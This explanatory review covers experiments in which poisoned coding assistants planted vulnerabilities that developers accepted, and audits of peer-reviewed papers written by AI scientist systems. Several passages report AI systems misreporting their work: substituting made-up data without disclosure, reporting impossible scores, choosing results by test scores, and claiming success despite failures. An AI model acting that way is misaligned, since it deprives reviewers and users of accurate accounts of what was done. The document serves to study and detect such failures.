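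### Planted flaws in the assistant's suggestions

In the experiments so far, the assistant gave different people different output, and the results don't show how many flawed suggestions each participant saw. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using assistants that suggested code with known vulnerabilities. It also included a survey that tested whether people recognise such flaws when asked to look for them.

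The survey had 238 respondents. Nearly 90% were students, though most had done some paid programming. Each respondent saw two pieces of code, each with one vulnerability, and had to identify the faulty lines. The first piece mishandled a secret key, and 41% found the flaw. The second used encryption wrongly, and 18% found the flaw. Only 8% found both.

If finding one flaw were unrelated to finding the other, about 7.6% of respondents would have found both by chance (0.41 × 0.18, calculated before rounding). The actual figure is almost the same, so respondents who spotted the first flaw were hardly better than the rest at spotting the second. Perhaps recognising a flaw depends more on having learned about it than on general skill at checking code. However, this result comes from only two pieces of code, and some respondents may have guessed.

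For the lab experiment, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers, 12 of them in cybersecurity, from three companies. Ten had an assistant that wrote code from a description, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. All 30 had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find a website's IP address by passing its name to a system command. In the instructions, the researchers asked them to store the social security numbers securely but did not mention that the assistants would offer insecure code.

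The table shows the share of developers in each group whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets are the share who had accepted that flaw from the assistant.

| Vulnerability | Assistant that wrote code on request | Assistant that completed lines | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
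| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

A fixed encryption key is written into the program, so anyone who can read the code can find it. The weak encryption mode encrypts identical blocks of text the same way, so patterns in the original remain visible. Command injection is like SQL injection, except that the attacker's text reaches the operating system instead of the database.

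Developers whose assistant wrote code on request accepted 33 of the 40 planted flaws, but they did not necessarily notice the other seven. One developer avoided the command flaw because she had chosen not to use the assistant for that task. Another accounts for three of the seven. He rejected the assistant's code on two tasks because he was unsure that it would work, and then wrote his own fixed encryption key.

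That leaves three cases in which a developer made the suggested approach safer, and one of those is doubtful. In that case, the developer's filter against command injection, as printed in the paper, blocks only two special characters. An attacker could use others, such as the semicolon, to add a command.

The developer who wrote that filter also realised that the encryption key should be random and tried to generate one, but ran into errors and, short of time, went back to the assistant's fixed key. Counting that case, developers in this group visibly reacted to about four of the 40 planted flaws. Oh and colleagues asked participants in interviews whether they had noticed the vulnerabilities, but do not report how many said yes.

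The group whose assistant completed lines of code accepted fewer planted flaws, probably because the assistant had fewer chances to suggest them rather than because the developers were more alert. Most began by searching the web, and several pasted in complete examples, which left the assistant with nothing to suggest. One developer started with a safe encryption mode but switched to the weak one when the assistant proposed it while he was dealing with an unrelated error. He also accepted a fixed key because he did not want to work out the right length himself.

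Developers with no AI tool wrote SQL injection flaws just as often as those whose assistant suggested them. Only one of the ten developers without a tool avoided the flaw, and that person said afterwards that it was an accident that came from changing the code until the errors went away. Eight of the ten avoided command injection, but only because they left an option at its default setting, which is safe. The bad suggestions therefore did the most harm on tasks where a developer working alone would probably have found a safe example online or kept a safe default.

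In the interviews, developers who had used the code-writing assistant said they had mainly checked the code's logic and whether its output was correct. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code they handed in. Most of the security specialists already knew about dangers such as SQL injection when the interviewers brought them up, though few knew much about secure encryption. They said they had focused on getting the programs to work in the time available, and overall they did no better than the other developers.

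The tasks were artificial, each group had only ten people, and nobody's job depended on the result. Developers might look harder at code their own company will use. But every task contained at least one planted flaw, so a developer who became suspicious early had several more chances to find one.

Another experiment with planted flaws tested what happens when developers receive a warning. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelancers to write code that stores passwords. Three of the four groups had an assistant that suggested MD5, an old method of scrambling data that protects passwords poorly. The researchers warned some participants about the insecure suggestion, but 32% of those warned still accepted a weak solution. They believed it was secure, and many were confident about it.

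### Not looking and not knowing

Of these studies, only Oh and colleagues' survey measured detection directly, by asking people to point to the flawed lines. Their lab experiment and the one by Naiakshina and colleagues measured false acceptance of planted flaws. Mousavi and colleagues' ratings measured whether people recognised that their own code was insecure, and the pilot by Biolo and colleagues measured repair. The others measured the security of finished code, which also depends on what the assistant offered and what people wrote themselves. Participants with an assistant always knew which suggestions came from a machine, so none of these studies can show what difference labelling the source of code would make.

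Programmers can miss a security flaw because they don't think to check for one, or because they check but can't recognize it. A reminder may be enough for those who didn't think to check, but the others need security knowledge they don't have.

Studies of password storage distinguish fairly well between programmers who don't think about security and those who don't know enough about it. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), which predates AI assistants, none of the participants without security instructions thought the passwords needed protecting. Those told to store the passwords securely did try, but none knew enough to meet the academic standards of the time.

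Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated this task with 21 students and 80 freelancers, who could use assistants such as ChatGPT. One student, who was given no instructions about security, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. Among other suggestions, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a strong method for storing passwords. The student adopted every suggestion except this one, but later said they would have stored the passwords securely at a company. The advice was on the screen, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the omission.

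Another student, whose instructions did mention security, copied a secure solution without knowing what a salt was (a random value that makes identical passwords look different in storage). Two others with the same instructions gave up on bcrypt because they could not or did not want to add it to their project, and asked ChatGPT for something simpler. One of them ended up with no salt.

Telling the freelancers to store passwords securely significantly improved their results. Those who focused on security and used an AI tool scored higher than people who did not use one. An assistant can supply knowledge that a programmer lacks, but usually only if someone asks for it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which observed 15 professionals from three generations of developers, also found that assistants leave out security measures unless the developer explicitly asks for them.

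Asking about security helps less when neither the programmer nor the assistant knows about the flaw. All of Mousavi and colleagues' participants knew that security counted, yet none of them checked the server's name, and Copilot added the check less than half the time even when the researchers asked it for a security review. Ignorance is a more likely explanation than inattention, both here and for the 41% of Braz and colleagues' programmers who could not find a vulnerability after learning that the code had one. Ignorance fits the security specialists who let SQL injection through in Oh and colleagues' experiment less well, since most of them recognised the danger as soon as someone mentioned it.

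## What flaws passed peer review in papers written by AI systems?

In 2025, reviewers for a machine-learning workshop gave passing scores to a paper written entirely by an AI system. Its central formula does not measure what the paper says it does, and almost all the test questions had probably appeared in the training data. The team behind the system published the paper, most of the reviews and its own inspection of the code, so readers can check which flaws the reviewers noticed. These are natural flaws, and the list is probably incomplete.

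### Three papers among 43

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the system, called the AI Scientist-v2, with university partners. According to the technical report (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025), it takes a broad topic, searches the literature and proposes ideas, then writes and runs many versions of the code for an experiment. It tries to repair versions that crash, develops the most promising ones further and writes a paper from the results. The whole process takes at most 15 hours.

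The team submitted three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025 about deep-learning ideas that did not work as hoped. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and accept more preliminary work. The organisers agreed to the experiment and mixed the three papers with 40 others. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

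Nobody edited the text, but people chose which papers the reviewers would see. The system proposed about 20 ideas, and about 20 more after the team asked for practical applications. The team picked three of these, had the system write several complete papers on each, and submitted the best one for each idea. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the experiment in *Nature*, lists the criteria as fit with the workshop's topic, correct formatting, and code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. For one paper, the team also downloaded a set of photographs by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size. Selecting the papers probably removed many of the worst flaws before review.

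| Paper | Reviewers' scores out of 10 | Team's own score, as a workshop paper | Team's own score, as a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Label noise | 3, 3 (in the two published reviews) | 3 | 2 |

On the workshop's scale, a score of 6 is just above the acceptance threshold and 3 is a clear rejection. The first paper's average score of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%.

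The paper never appeared at the workshop. The team had agreed with the organisers to withdraw any paper that passed review, because researchers had not yet settled whether to publish AI-generated work alongside human work. The organisers therefore skipped the final meta-review, in which they could have overruled the reviewers. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers might have rejected the paper at that stage. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

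### What was wrong with the accepted paper

The paper tests compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who can work out 3+4 and 7×2 should also be able to work out 3×2 without having seen it before. The paper uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. It computes its answer from the last hidden state.

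Training adjusts the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. The AI Scientist-v2 added a penalty to it:

L = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖², summed from t = 1 to t = T − 1

Here T is the number of symbols, h(t) is the hidden state after symbol t, and ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖² is the squared distance between consecutive hidden states. For 3+4, T is 3, and the penalty is the average of two squared distances, one for the change on reading the plus sign and one for the change on reading the 4. The paper argues that keeping these changes small should encourage the network to build its answers out of parts. In the experiments, the penalty did not help and sometimes did harm, which the paper reports as a negative result.

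Emmy Liu, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who studies compositional reasoning in language models, criticised this argument in *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*, an April 2025 post on her blog Idle Words. She pointed out that a hidden state that never changes satisfies the penalty perfectly, because every distance is zero. But compositionality roughly means that the output is a definite function of the inputs, and a network with a constant hidden state ignores nearly all of its input. Its state is the same after reading 3 + 4 as after reading 3 × 9, so it has to give the same answer to both.

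The trained networks did not necessarily end up like this, because a network that reads only the first digit gets most sums wrong, which raises the ordinary loss. The objection still shows that a low penalty is not evidence of compositional reasoning, although the paper treats it as such. It also makes the negative result less interesting, because there was little reason to expect the penalty to work.

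When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that it applied the penalty to embeddings instead of hidden states. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the network combines it with the others. The simplest way to reduce this version of the penalty to zero is to give every symbol the same embedding, but then the network cannot distinguish 3 from 4 or plus from times. Liu thought this made even less sense than the version in the paper, but Yamada and colleagues considered it an interesting approach with a misleading description.

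A more serious problem was that the test set overlapped with the training set. The paper says that the networks had not seen the 200 test expressions during training, which is essential for a test of new combinations. But the code draws both sets at random from expressions made of two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator. With addition and multiplication, only 162 such expressions exist (9 × 9 × 2), and the training set contains 1,000 draws. Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with these two operators and report that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

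The real overlap was probably close to 100%. The chance that a given expression never comes up in 1,000 random draws from 162 is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the training set should contain nearly every possible test expression. The lower figure seems to come from counting repeated test expressions only once, since 200 random draws contain about 115 different expressions, roughly 57% of 200. Even with all four arithmetic operators, about 95% of the test questions would have appeared in training. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether the networks had memorised expressions from the training set.

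Other flaws were visible in the paper itself. According to an appendix, adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input, made little difference. But the figure beside that text shows the network with attention reaching 100% accuracy, well above the basic network. The paper also credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

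| Flaw | Where a reader could find it | The two published reviews | The team's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low penalty does not show compositional reasoning | Formula | One asked for more intuition | Raised in a margin comment |
| The penalty applies to embeddings | Code | Not mentioned | Found |
| Test expressions also appear in training | Code | Not mentioned | Found, but probably underestimated |
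| The text on attention contradicts the figure | Appendix | Not mentioned | Found |
| Wrong source for the LSTM | References | Not mentioned | Found |

The paper had no code appendix, so the reviewers can hardly be blamed for missing the second flaw, and the third was also hard to find. A suspicious reader might have noticed that there are too few one-digit sums to fill both sets, but the paper also mentions more complex expressions, which would provide many more problems.

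### Why the scores ranged from 2 to 7

One of the two published reviews is much more detailed than the other. Its reviewer gave the paper a 7, was confident in the assessment, praised the experiments and asked why the penalty should encourage compositionality. This reviewer had noticed the gap in the argument but treated it as something to explain better, whereas Liu considered it a reason to reject the idea. The other reviewer gave a 6 in a few sentences, with a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's form means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The third reviewer did not reply when the team asked for permission to publish the review.

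Yamada and colleagues write that all the reviewers wanted a clearer justification for the penalty, but the short review's only recommendation is to try the method on other tasks.

Liu gave the paper 2 out of 10 and called its flaws very obvious. She estimated that it took about five minutes to read as far as the formula in the method section. But she had advantages over the reviewers: she knew that an AI had written the paper, she specialises in its subject, and her copy already had the team's critical comments in the margins. She says that she was not looking for flaws when she began to read. Her objection to the formula is correct, but knowing that an AI wrote the paper may have lowered her score, and her post doesn't show whether she would have been as harsh on an unlabelled submission.

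The system's builders had the opposite bias, if any, since they had a stake in the paper's success. They identified more of its flaws than anyone else but still called it technically sound, and they judged it good enough for a workshop but not for the main conference. The gap between their 5 and Liu's 2 therefore reflects disagreement about how much each flaw should count more than differences in which flaws they found. Liu complained that the team's review dwelt on minor details. That is a little unfair, because the team wrote in a margin comment that the paper had not shown that a lower penalty leads to more compositionality. However, they did not elaborate, and they did not treat the problem as fatal in their overall assessment.

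Liu blames overloaded reviewers and says a bad paper can get through if it happens to get three reviewers who barely read it. This explanation fits the short review better than the long one, whose author had clearly engaged with the experiments. Nobody recorded how long the reviewers spent.

### What reviewers caught in the two weaker papers

The reviewers were more critical of the other two papers, and some of their complaints pointed towards flaws that could be confirmed only by reading the code. The label-noise paper studies how wrong labels in training data affect a model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It concludes that standard remedies, including temperature scaling, help only a little, but the AI Scientist-v2 had written code for temperature scaling and never used it. One reviewer remarked that the paper mentioned temperature scaling without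 making its effect clear, and another could not see how the main text supported the paper's claims. Neither suggested that the experiment had never been run.

The same paper misreports numbers shown in its own graphs. It gives an accuracy of about 85% where the graph shows 75%, and a calibration error of up to 0.35 where the graph shows at most 0.24. Neither published review mentions these mismatches, possibly because the figures were hard to read, as both reviewers complained. The reviewers also noticed citations that had come out as question marks, and one called the paper an unfinished draft. Better formatting would remove these warning signs without making the system any more reliable.

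Reviewers reacted in quite different ways to one flaw in the pest-detection paper. The paper describes "multi-dataset training", in which a model supposedly learns from satellite pictures, medical images and everyday photographs to become better at recognising crop pests. No model learned from more than one of these sets. The AI Scientist-v2 had written a version that combined them, but could not get it to run and used a simpler one instead.

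The reviewer who gave the paper a 3 asked what multi-dataset training could mean when the datasets had different numbers of categories. The reviewer who gave it a 7 listed multi-dataset training among its useful strategies. The third reviewer, who gave it a 4, focused on other weaknesses, such as the missing justification for its measure of robustness. The paper would have passed if the second reviewer had been the only one. None of the three could have known that the experiments used about 2,500 photographs instead of the 25,126 reported.

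### What one accepted paper in three can show

The experiment shows that a paper can pass workshop review even when its central argument is faulty and one of its tests does not measure what the paper says it does. It does not give a detection rate, because the workshop asked reviewers for an overall judgement rather than a list of errors. Reviewers may have noticed more flaws than the two published reviews mention.

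One acceptance in three is also weak evidence about whether AI-written papers are especially good at getting past reviewers. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student would get one paper in three accepted at a venue that accepts 70%. If each paper had an independent 70% chance, at least one of the three would pass 97% of the time, and no more than one would pass 22% of the time. Even if each had only a 30% chance, at least one would pass about two times in three. The result is therefore compatible with AI-written papers being either somewhat or much worse than the workshop's average.

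Acceptance decisions also vary with the reviewers. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 that measured how consistently human reviewers judged the same submissions. By their figures, 52% of the papers accepted in one set of decisions were rejected in the other. Three other reviewers might easily have rejected the compositional paper or accepted the pest-detection paper.

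We can't tell whether reviewers miss more in AI-written papers unless someone inspects the human-written submissions just as closely. Nobody has published the code errors in the workshop's other 40 papers, and some of those may also have had test questions in their training data. The team picked the best of several papers for each idea, so the three submissions don't show how often the system produces work that would pass. Yamada and colleagues say they did not set out to measure this.

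### Carl, Zochi and the human share

Other companies announced similar successes in 2025, usually with more human help. Autoscience, a start-up, submitted four papers by its system Carl to ICLR 2025 workshops, which accepted three. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), the reviewers did not know an AI was involved, and the amount of human work varied by paper. Carl later had a full-length workshop paper accepted. The company says people made only minor edits to that paper's citations and formatting (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*).

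Sakana AI's announcement mentions a competitor, possibly Autoscience, whose papers went to an ICLR track for very short papers with a deliberately low bar for acceptance. People had written the related-work sections and polished the language. The track accepted the papers even though the reviewers recommended rejection on average, so we can't tell from the acceptances whether the reviewers had seen the flaws.

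Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test when the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted one of its papers for the main proceedings. The paper presents a method for getting language models to ignore their safety rules over several turns of conversation. According to Intology's announcement, reproduced in *zochi publishes a paper*, people only helped prepare the manuscript, typically with figures, citation formatting and minor fixes. Scientific American adds that people verified the results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers. People may therefore already have removed the kind of error that the AI Scientist-v2 left in its code by the time the ACL reviewers saw the paper.

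The Nature article of March 2026 reports the same workshop submissions from 2025, though some people mistake it for another success. It lists incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. Jeff Clune, one of its authors, told Scientific American that the papers were "okay but not great". Joeran Beel and colleagues had already independently evaluated the first version of the AI Scientist.

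Producing such papers has become much easier since then. In June 2026, Raffel wrote in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that ordinary coding agents could easily produce workshop-quality papers with very little human help. He got a plausible submission in a few hours by giving an agent a few papers to start from and a general outline of how research works. The newer papers may be less flawed than the one from 2025, which relied on much weaker models, but they may also reach reviewers without the selection and checking that Sakana's team carried out.

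### Papers with AI lead authors at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its first author. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Three language models reviewed all 253 complete submissions, and the 79 with the highest scores went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. No human reviewed the other 174, so the human reviews cover only the papers that the models scored highest. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

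People contributed to many of the papers. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23% of the submissions, but for only 15% of the accepted papers. Human help may have improved the papers, or more careful researchers may have both helped more and chosen better projects.

Bianchi and colleagues give examples of the human reviewers' criticisms but don't count flaws. One reviewer suspected that a paper on generating human-like text had either left experiments unfinished or reported only favourable results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the AI reviewers, had called the same paper technically flawless. Another human reviewer objected that a study covered only off-peak conditions and used simplified models of demand. Some reviewers found papers technically correct but uncreative. Unlike the reviewers at the ICLR workshop, they all knew that an AI was the lead author, which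 may have made them more sceptical. There were also no human-led papers for comparison.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe their four attempts to have a chain of six AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted after passing both the AI reviewers and the human one. They list implementation drift as a recurring problem, in which the agents move away from the planned method when it proves hard to carry out. The pest-detection paper seems to have had the same problem. Reviewers can't easily see this drift if the finished paper still describes the original plan.

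Invented references are much easier to spot, because a reader only has to look up the title. The organisers of Agents4Science ran a program that searched the web for every reference and flagged those without a match. It flagged nothing in 111 submissions (44%) and at least one reference in each of the other 142. Some of the flagged references may be real but obscure or misspelt, and Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many were. The human co-authors could have looked up the same titles before submitting. Some told the organisers that a high proportion of the references their systems produced were invented or barely relevant.

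Papers with invented references also get into established conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined all the papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist. The reviewers missed these references or did not insist on their removal, unless the authors added them after the review. We don't know how many papers reviewers rejected or corrected because of invented references, so this count does not give a detection rate either.

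## Can flaws in an AI-run experiment be found from the paper alone?

Some flaws can't be found by reading the paper, because a sound experiment could have produced the same text. If a system tries ten models and describes only the best one, every sentence in the paper may be true, but readers can't tell that the other nine existed. In one test, an AI auditor did little better than chance at spotting four flaws of this kind from the papers alone, but it did much better with the workflow records. People who compared AI-written papers with their code and logs have also found serious errors, including invented results. Readers who know the subject well enough can spot other flaws in the text.

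### Four flaws that a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied two open-source AI scientist systems: the AI Scientist-v2, which wrote the workshop paper that passed review in 2025, and Agent Laboratory, which works through similar stages from literature review to finished report. Both systems had to train a program to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a fixed rule. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew what scores an honest experiment could reach. They set up situations where a system might go wrong, but the systems made the mistakes on their own, so these are natural flaws. The experiments date from 2025, and today's models may behave differently.

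An unsuitable benchmark, or standard set of test problems, can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a program for reading handwriting gets 98% right on neatly printed capitals but would get only 60% right on doctors' notes. A paper can name the easier benchmark and report the score correctly without mentioning that the harder one exists. A specialist may know about the harder one and ask why it is missing, so this flaw is probably the easiest of the four to suspect from the text.

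Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 benchmarks at five levels of difficulty, sometimes with the best known score on each. Of the AI Scientist-v2 research plans that named a benchmark, 47% used one from the easiest level when the scores were included, compared with 18% when they were not. Agent Laboratory did not select by difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it chose a benchmark, it chose the first four on the list regardless of their order, and a reader of the finished paper would have no reason to suspect this.

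Data leakage means information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them also appear in the training data. A model that gets those 300 right because it was trained on them, and 70% of the others, will score 79%, but it would score only 70% on new questions. The paper might describe the two sets in the same words whether or not they overlapped. The accepted workshop paper had this flaw, and its reviewers had no code to check.

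To detect leakage, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test sequences the wrong label without telling the systems. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on those sequences, so with 20% of the labels wrong, a score without leakage could not be much above 80%. In four of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%.

The code and logs showed that the systems had sometimes replaced the benchmark with a small sample of it or with data they had made up. They had not trained on the test data, which was the cause the researchers were looking for. Some of the papers did not disclose the replacement, and Undark reports that the systems seemed to present such results as if they came from the original data. A reader might distrust a score of 100%, but would have to know about the wrong labels to tell that it was impossible. In one run, Agent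 Laboratory used invented data and reported 66%, below the 70% limit for that run, so even the researchers' check against that limit would not have flagged it.

Metric misuse means choosing a score that makes the result look better or does not fit the question. A metric is the formula that turns a model's answers into a score. The systems could choose between two metrics, one that gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes and one that gave more weight to sequences with many different colours. Suppose a model is tested on just two sequences. It gets the one with four shapes and one colour wrong, and the one with one shape and four colours right. Its shape-weighted score is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, and its colour-weighted score is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. A paper that reported only the 80% would be accurate but misleading.

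Luo and colleagues added wrong labels that lowered one score more than the other, to see whether the systems would report only the better one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on the order of the metrics in its instructions. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that metric had the lower score. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, but in many runs it used its own measures instead. The researchers found no evidence of intentional misuse. A reader who sees only one metric in the paper can't tell whether the system chose it for a good reason, for a bad reason, or because it was listed first.

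### How picking the best result inflates a score

Selecting the best result after seeing the test scores is misleading even when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that they would get 70% of an endless supply of questions right. On a test of 200 questions, each model's score varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the models' luck is independent, the best of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so a paper that reports only that score will give about 75%.

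| Equal models tried | Average best score, 200 questions | Average best score, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 71.1% |

The winner would drop back to 70% on new questions. The inflation is smaller if the models tend to get the same questions right, and a large test nearly removes it. A reader can usually find the size of the test in the paper and work out how much selection could inflate the score, but the number of models tried may appear only in the logs.

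Luo and colleagues tested the part of each system that selects which result to develop or report. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training results had the worst test score. A system that did not use test scores would have kept selecting the same candidate.

The AI Scientist-v2 chose the candidate with the best training results in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never chose the candidate with the worst training results before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterward, when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. It chose the candidate with the best training results in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after, and the one with the worst in 1% before and 10% after. The experiment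 shows that test scores influenced the selection, but it does not measure how much this influence inflated the scores in finished papers.

### An AI auditor with and without the records

The researchers then tested whether an auditor, a language model rather than a person, could find the four flaws. For each flaw, the auditor judged a set of projects, half of them flawed. It knew which flaw to look for and had either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. Some flaws were rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them, for example by changing the code to include the test data in the training data and then editing the logs to match.

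*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the latest version of the study, the auditor was right about 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% with the workflow records. Guessing would be right half the time.

When half the projects are flawed, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate equals twice the accuracy minus 100%. The auditor therefore flagged flawed projects only about 7 percentage points more often than sound ones when it had only the paper, and 63 points more often when it also had the records. Assuming the auditor favoured neither answer, its d′ rose from about 0.2 to 1.8.

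Both figures come from a language model, so they are a better guide to how much evidence the text and the records contain than to how often people would find the flaws. Each is a minimum. A better auditor could find more than 81.5% with the records, and a specialist with only the text might exceed 53.7% by noticing an odd benchmark that the model accepted. But expertise can't help when the paper would read the same with or without the flaw. People might also do worse than the model with the records, because there is so much to read.

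The auditor was warned about one particular flaw, but an ordinary reviewer would have to think of all four, along with everything else that might be wrong. The test also mixed planted flaws with natural ones, which may be harder to find.

Logs and code help only if the mistake shows up in them. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, compared an AI auditor with software that traced each number in a report back to its source. The software flagged all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match the results file or the log, but none of another 25 where the report, results file and log all had the same wrong result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases.

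The AI auditor was less reliable on scientific code. Over eight readings, it flagged 88% of the faulty pieces of code but also 69% of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that a single step did not solve the whole research problem. When Dong rewrote the instructions to focus on the step, it flagged 73% of the faulty pieces and 36% of the correct ones. In the tests on results and data, some apparent false alarms were real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced into the supposedly clean material.

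Journals could ask for the records, as Luo and colleagues recommend, but the final code might not be enough, because it may not show the nine models that the system tried and dropped. *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, a collection of 558 complete runs by AI agents on scientific tasks, is an example of fuller records. For every step, it includes the agent's stated reasoning, tool use, observations, errors and stated confidence.

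### People who checked papers against the work

Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran the first version of the AI Scientist themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), so they had everything it produced. They asked the system for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. It proposed twelve experiments, and five failed because of coding errors. According to Liu and colleagues, who cite a later version of the evaluation, four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

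An invented number looks just like a measured one unless it conflicts with something else in the paper. A reader who had only the seven papers also wouldn't know that five other experiments had failed, and might think the system was more reliable than it was.

Many other flaws were visible without any records. Beel and colleagues found missing figures, repeated sections and a placeholder that read "Conclusions Here". The system also classed micro-batching, an established training technique, as a new idea. One experiment meant to save energy improved accuracy but used more computation. A reader could have noticed that contradiction if the paper reported the amount of computation.

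The evaluation was small, and a third-year undergraduate set up and ran the system. The system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its error rates don't apply to current systems. Each paper cost $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work. Carefully comparing a paper with its code and logs could easily take longer, which makes the comparison tempting to skip.

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) checked papers written by their system against the code it produced, and published the annotated papers. Jr. AI Scientist starts from an existing paper and its code, looks for a limitation and tries to improve the method. This should make checking easier, because a person can compare the new code with the original, human-written code.

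The system writes its paper after the experiments and then revises it in response to a language model's comments. These revisions can add a claim without a new experiment to support it, so it makes sense to check the final text, not just an early draft, against the code. Like Sakana's team, Miyai and colleagues were inspecting a system they had built and had a stake in how others saw it.

Records can also show that a system has misjudged its own results. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents sometimes declared success despite failures that were obvious to people who could see the experiments. A reader of a paper by the same agents might see only the declaration of success.

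None of these three audits gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the people checking the work missed.

### Flaws that the original researchers saw in the text

Reviewers needed only to read the papers to reject the AI-run research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from Princeton University and other institutions. The team took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. It gave each question to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and access to computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They had worked on the same questions for months, so they knew far more about them than most reviewers would.

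The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons, and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. They also found the writing dense and thought the papers added too little to earlier work.

The agents had ideas similar to the original authors', but rejected them after tests on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated. They presented the negative results as substantial findings. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so a negative result from one is weak evidence that there is no effect. A careful reader can spot this problem without the code if the paper describes the data honestly.

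Most reviewers might still miss it. Most of the medical reviewers in Baxt's trial missed a similar mismatch between results and conclusions. The original authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had much more expertise in the exact question, and they knew an AI had written the paper. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question.

Bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems while the agents were still working. The agents asked for dozens of these reviews, and none of the ones they generated themselves recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. When the researchers repeated one of the two projects with a different model and agent software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared.

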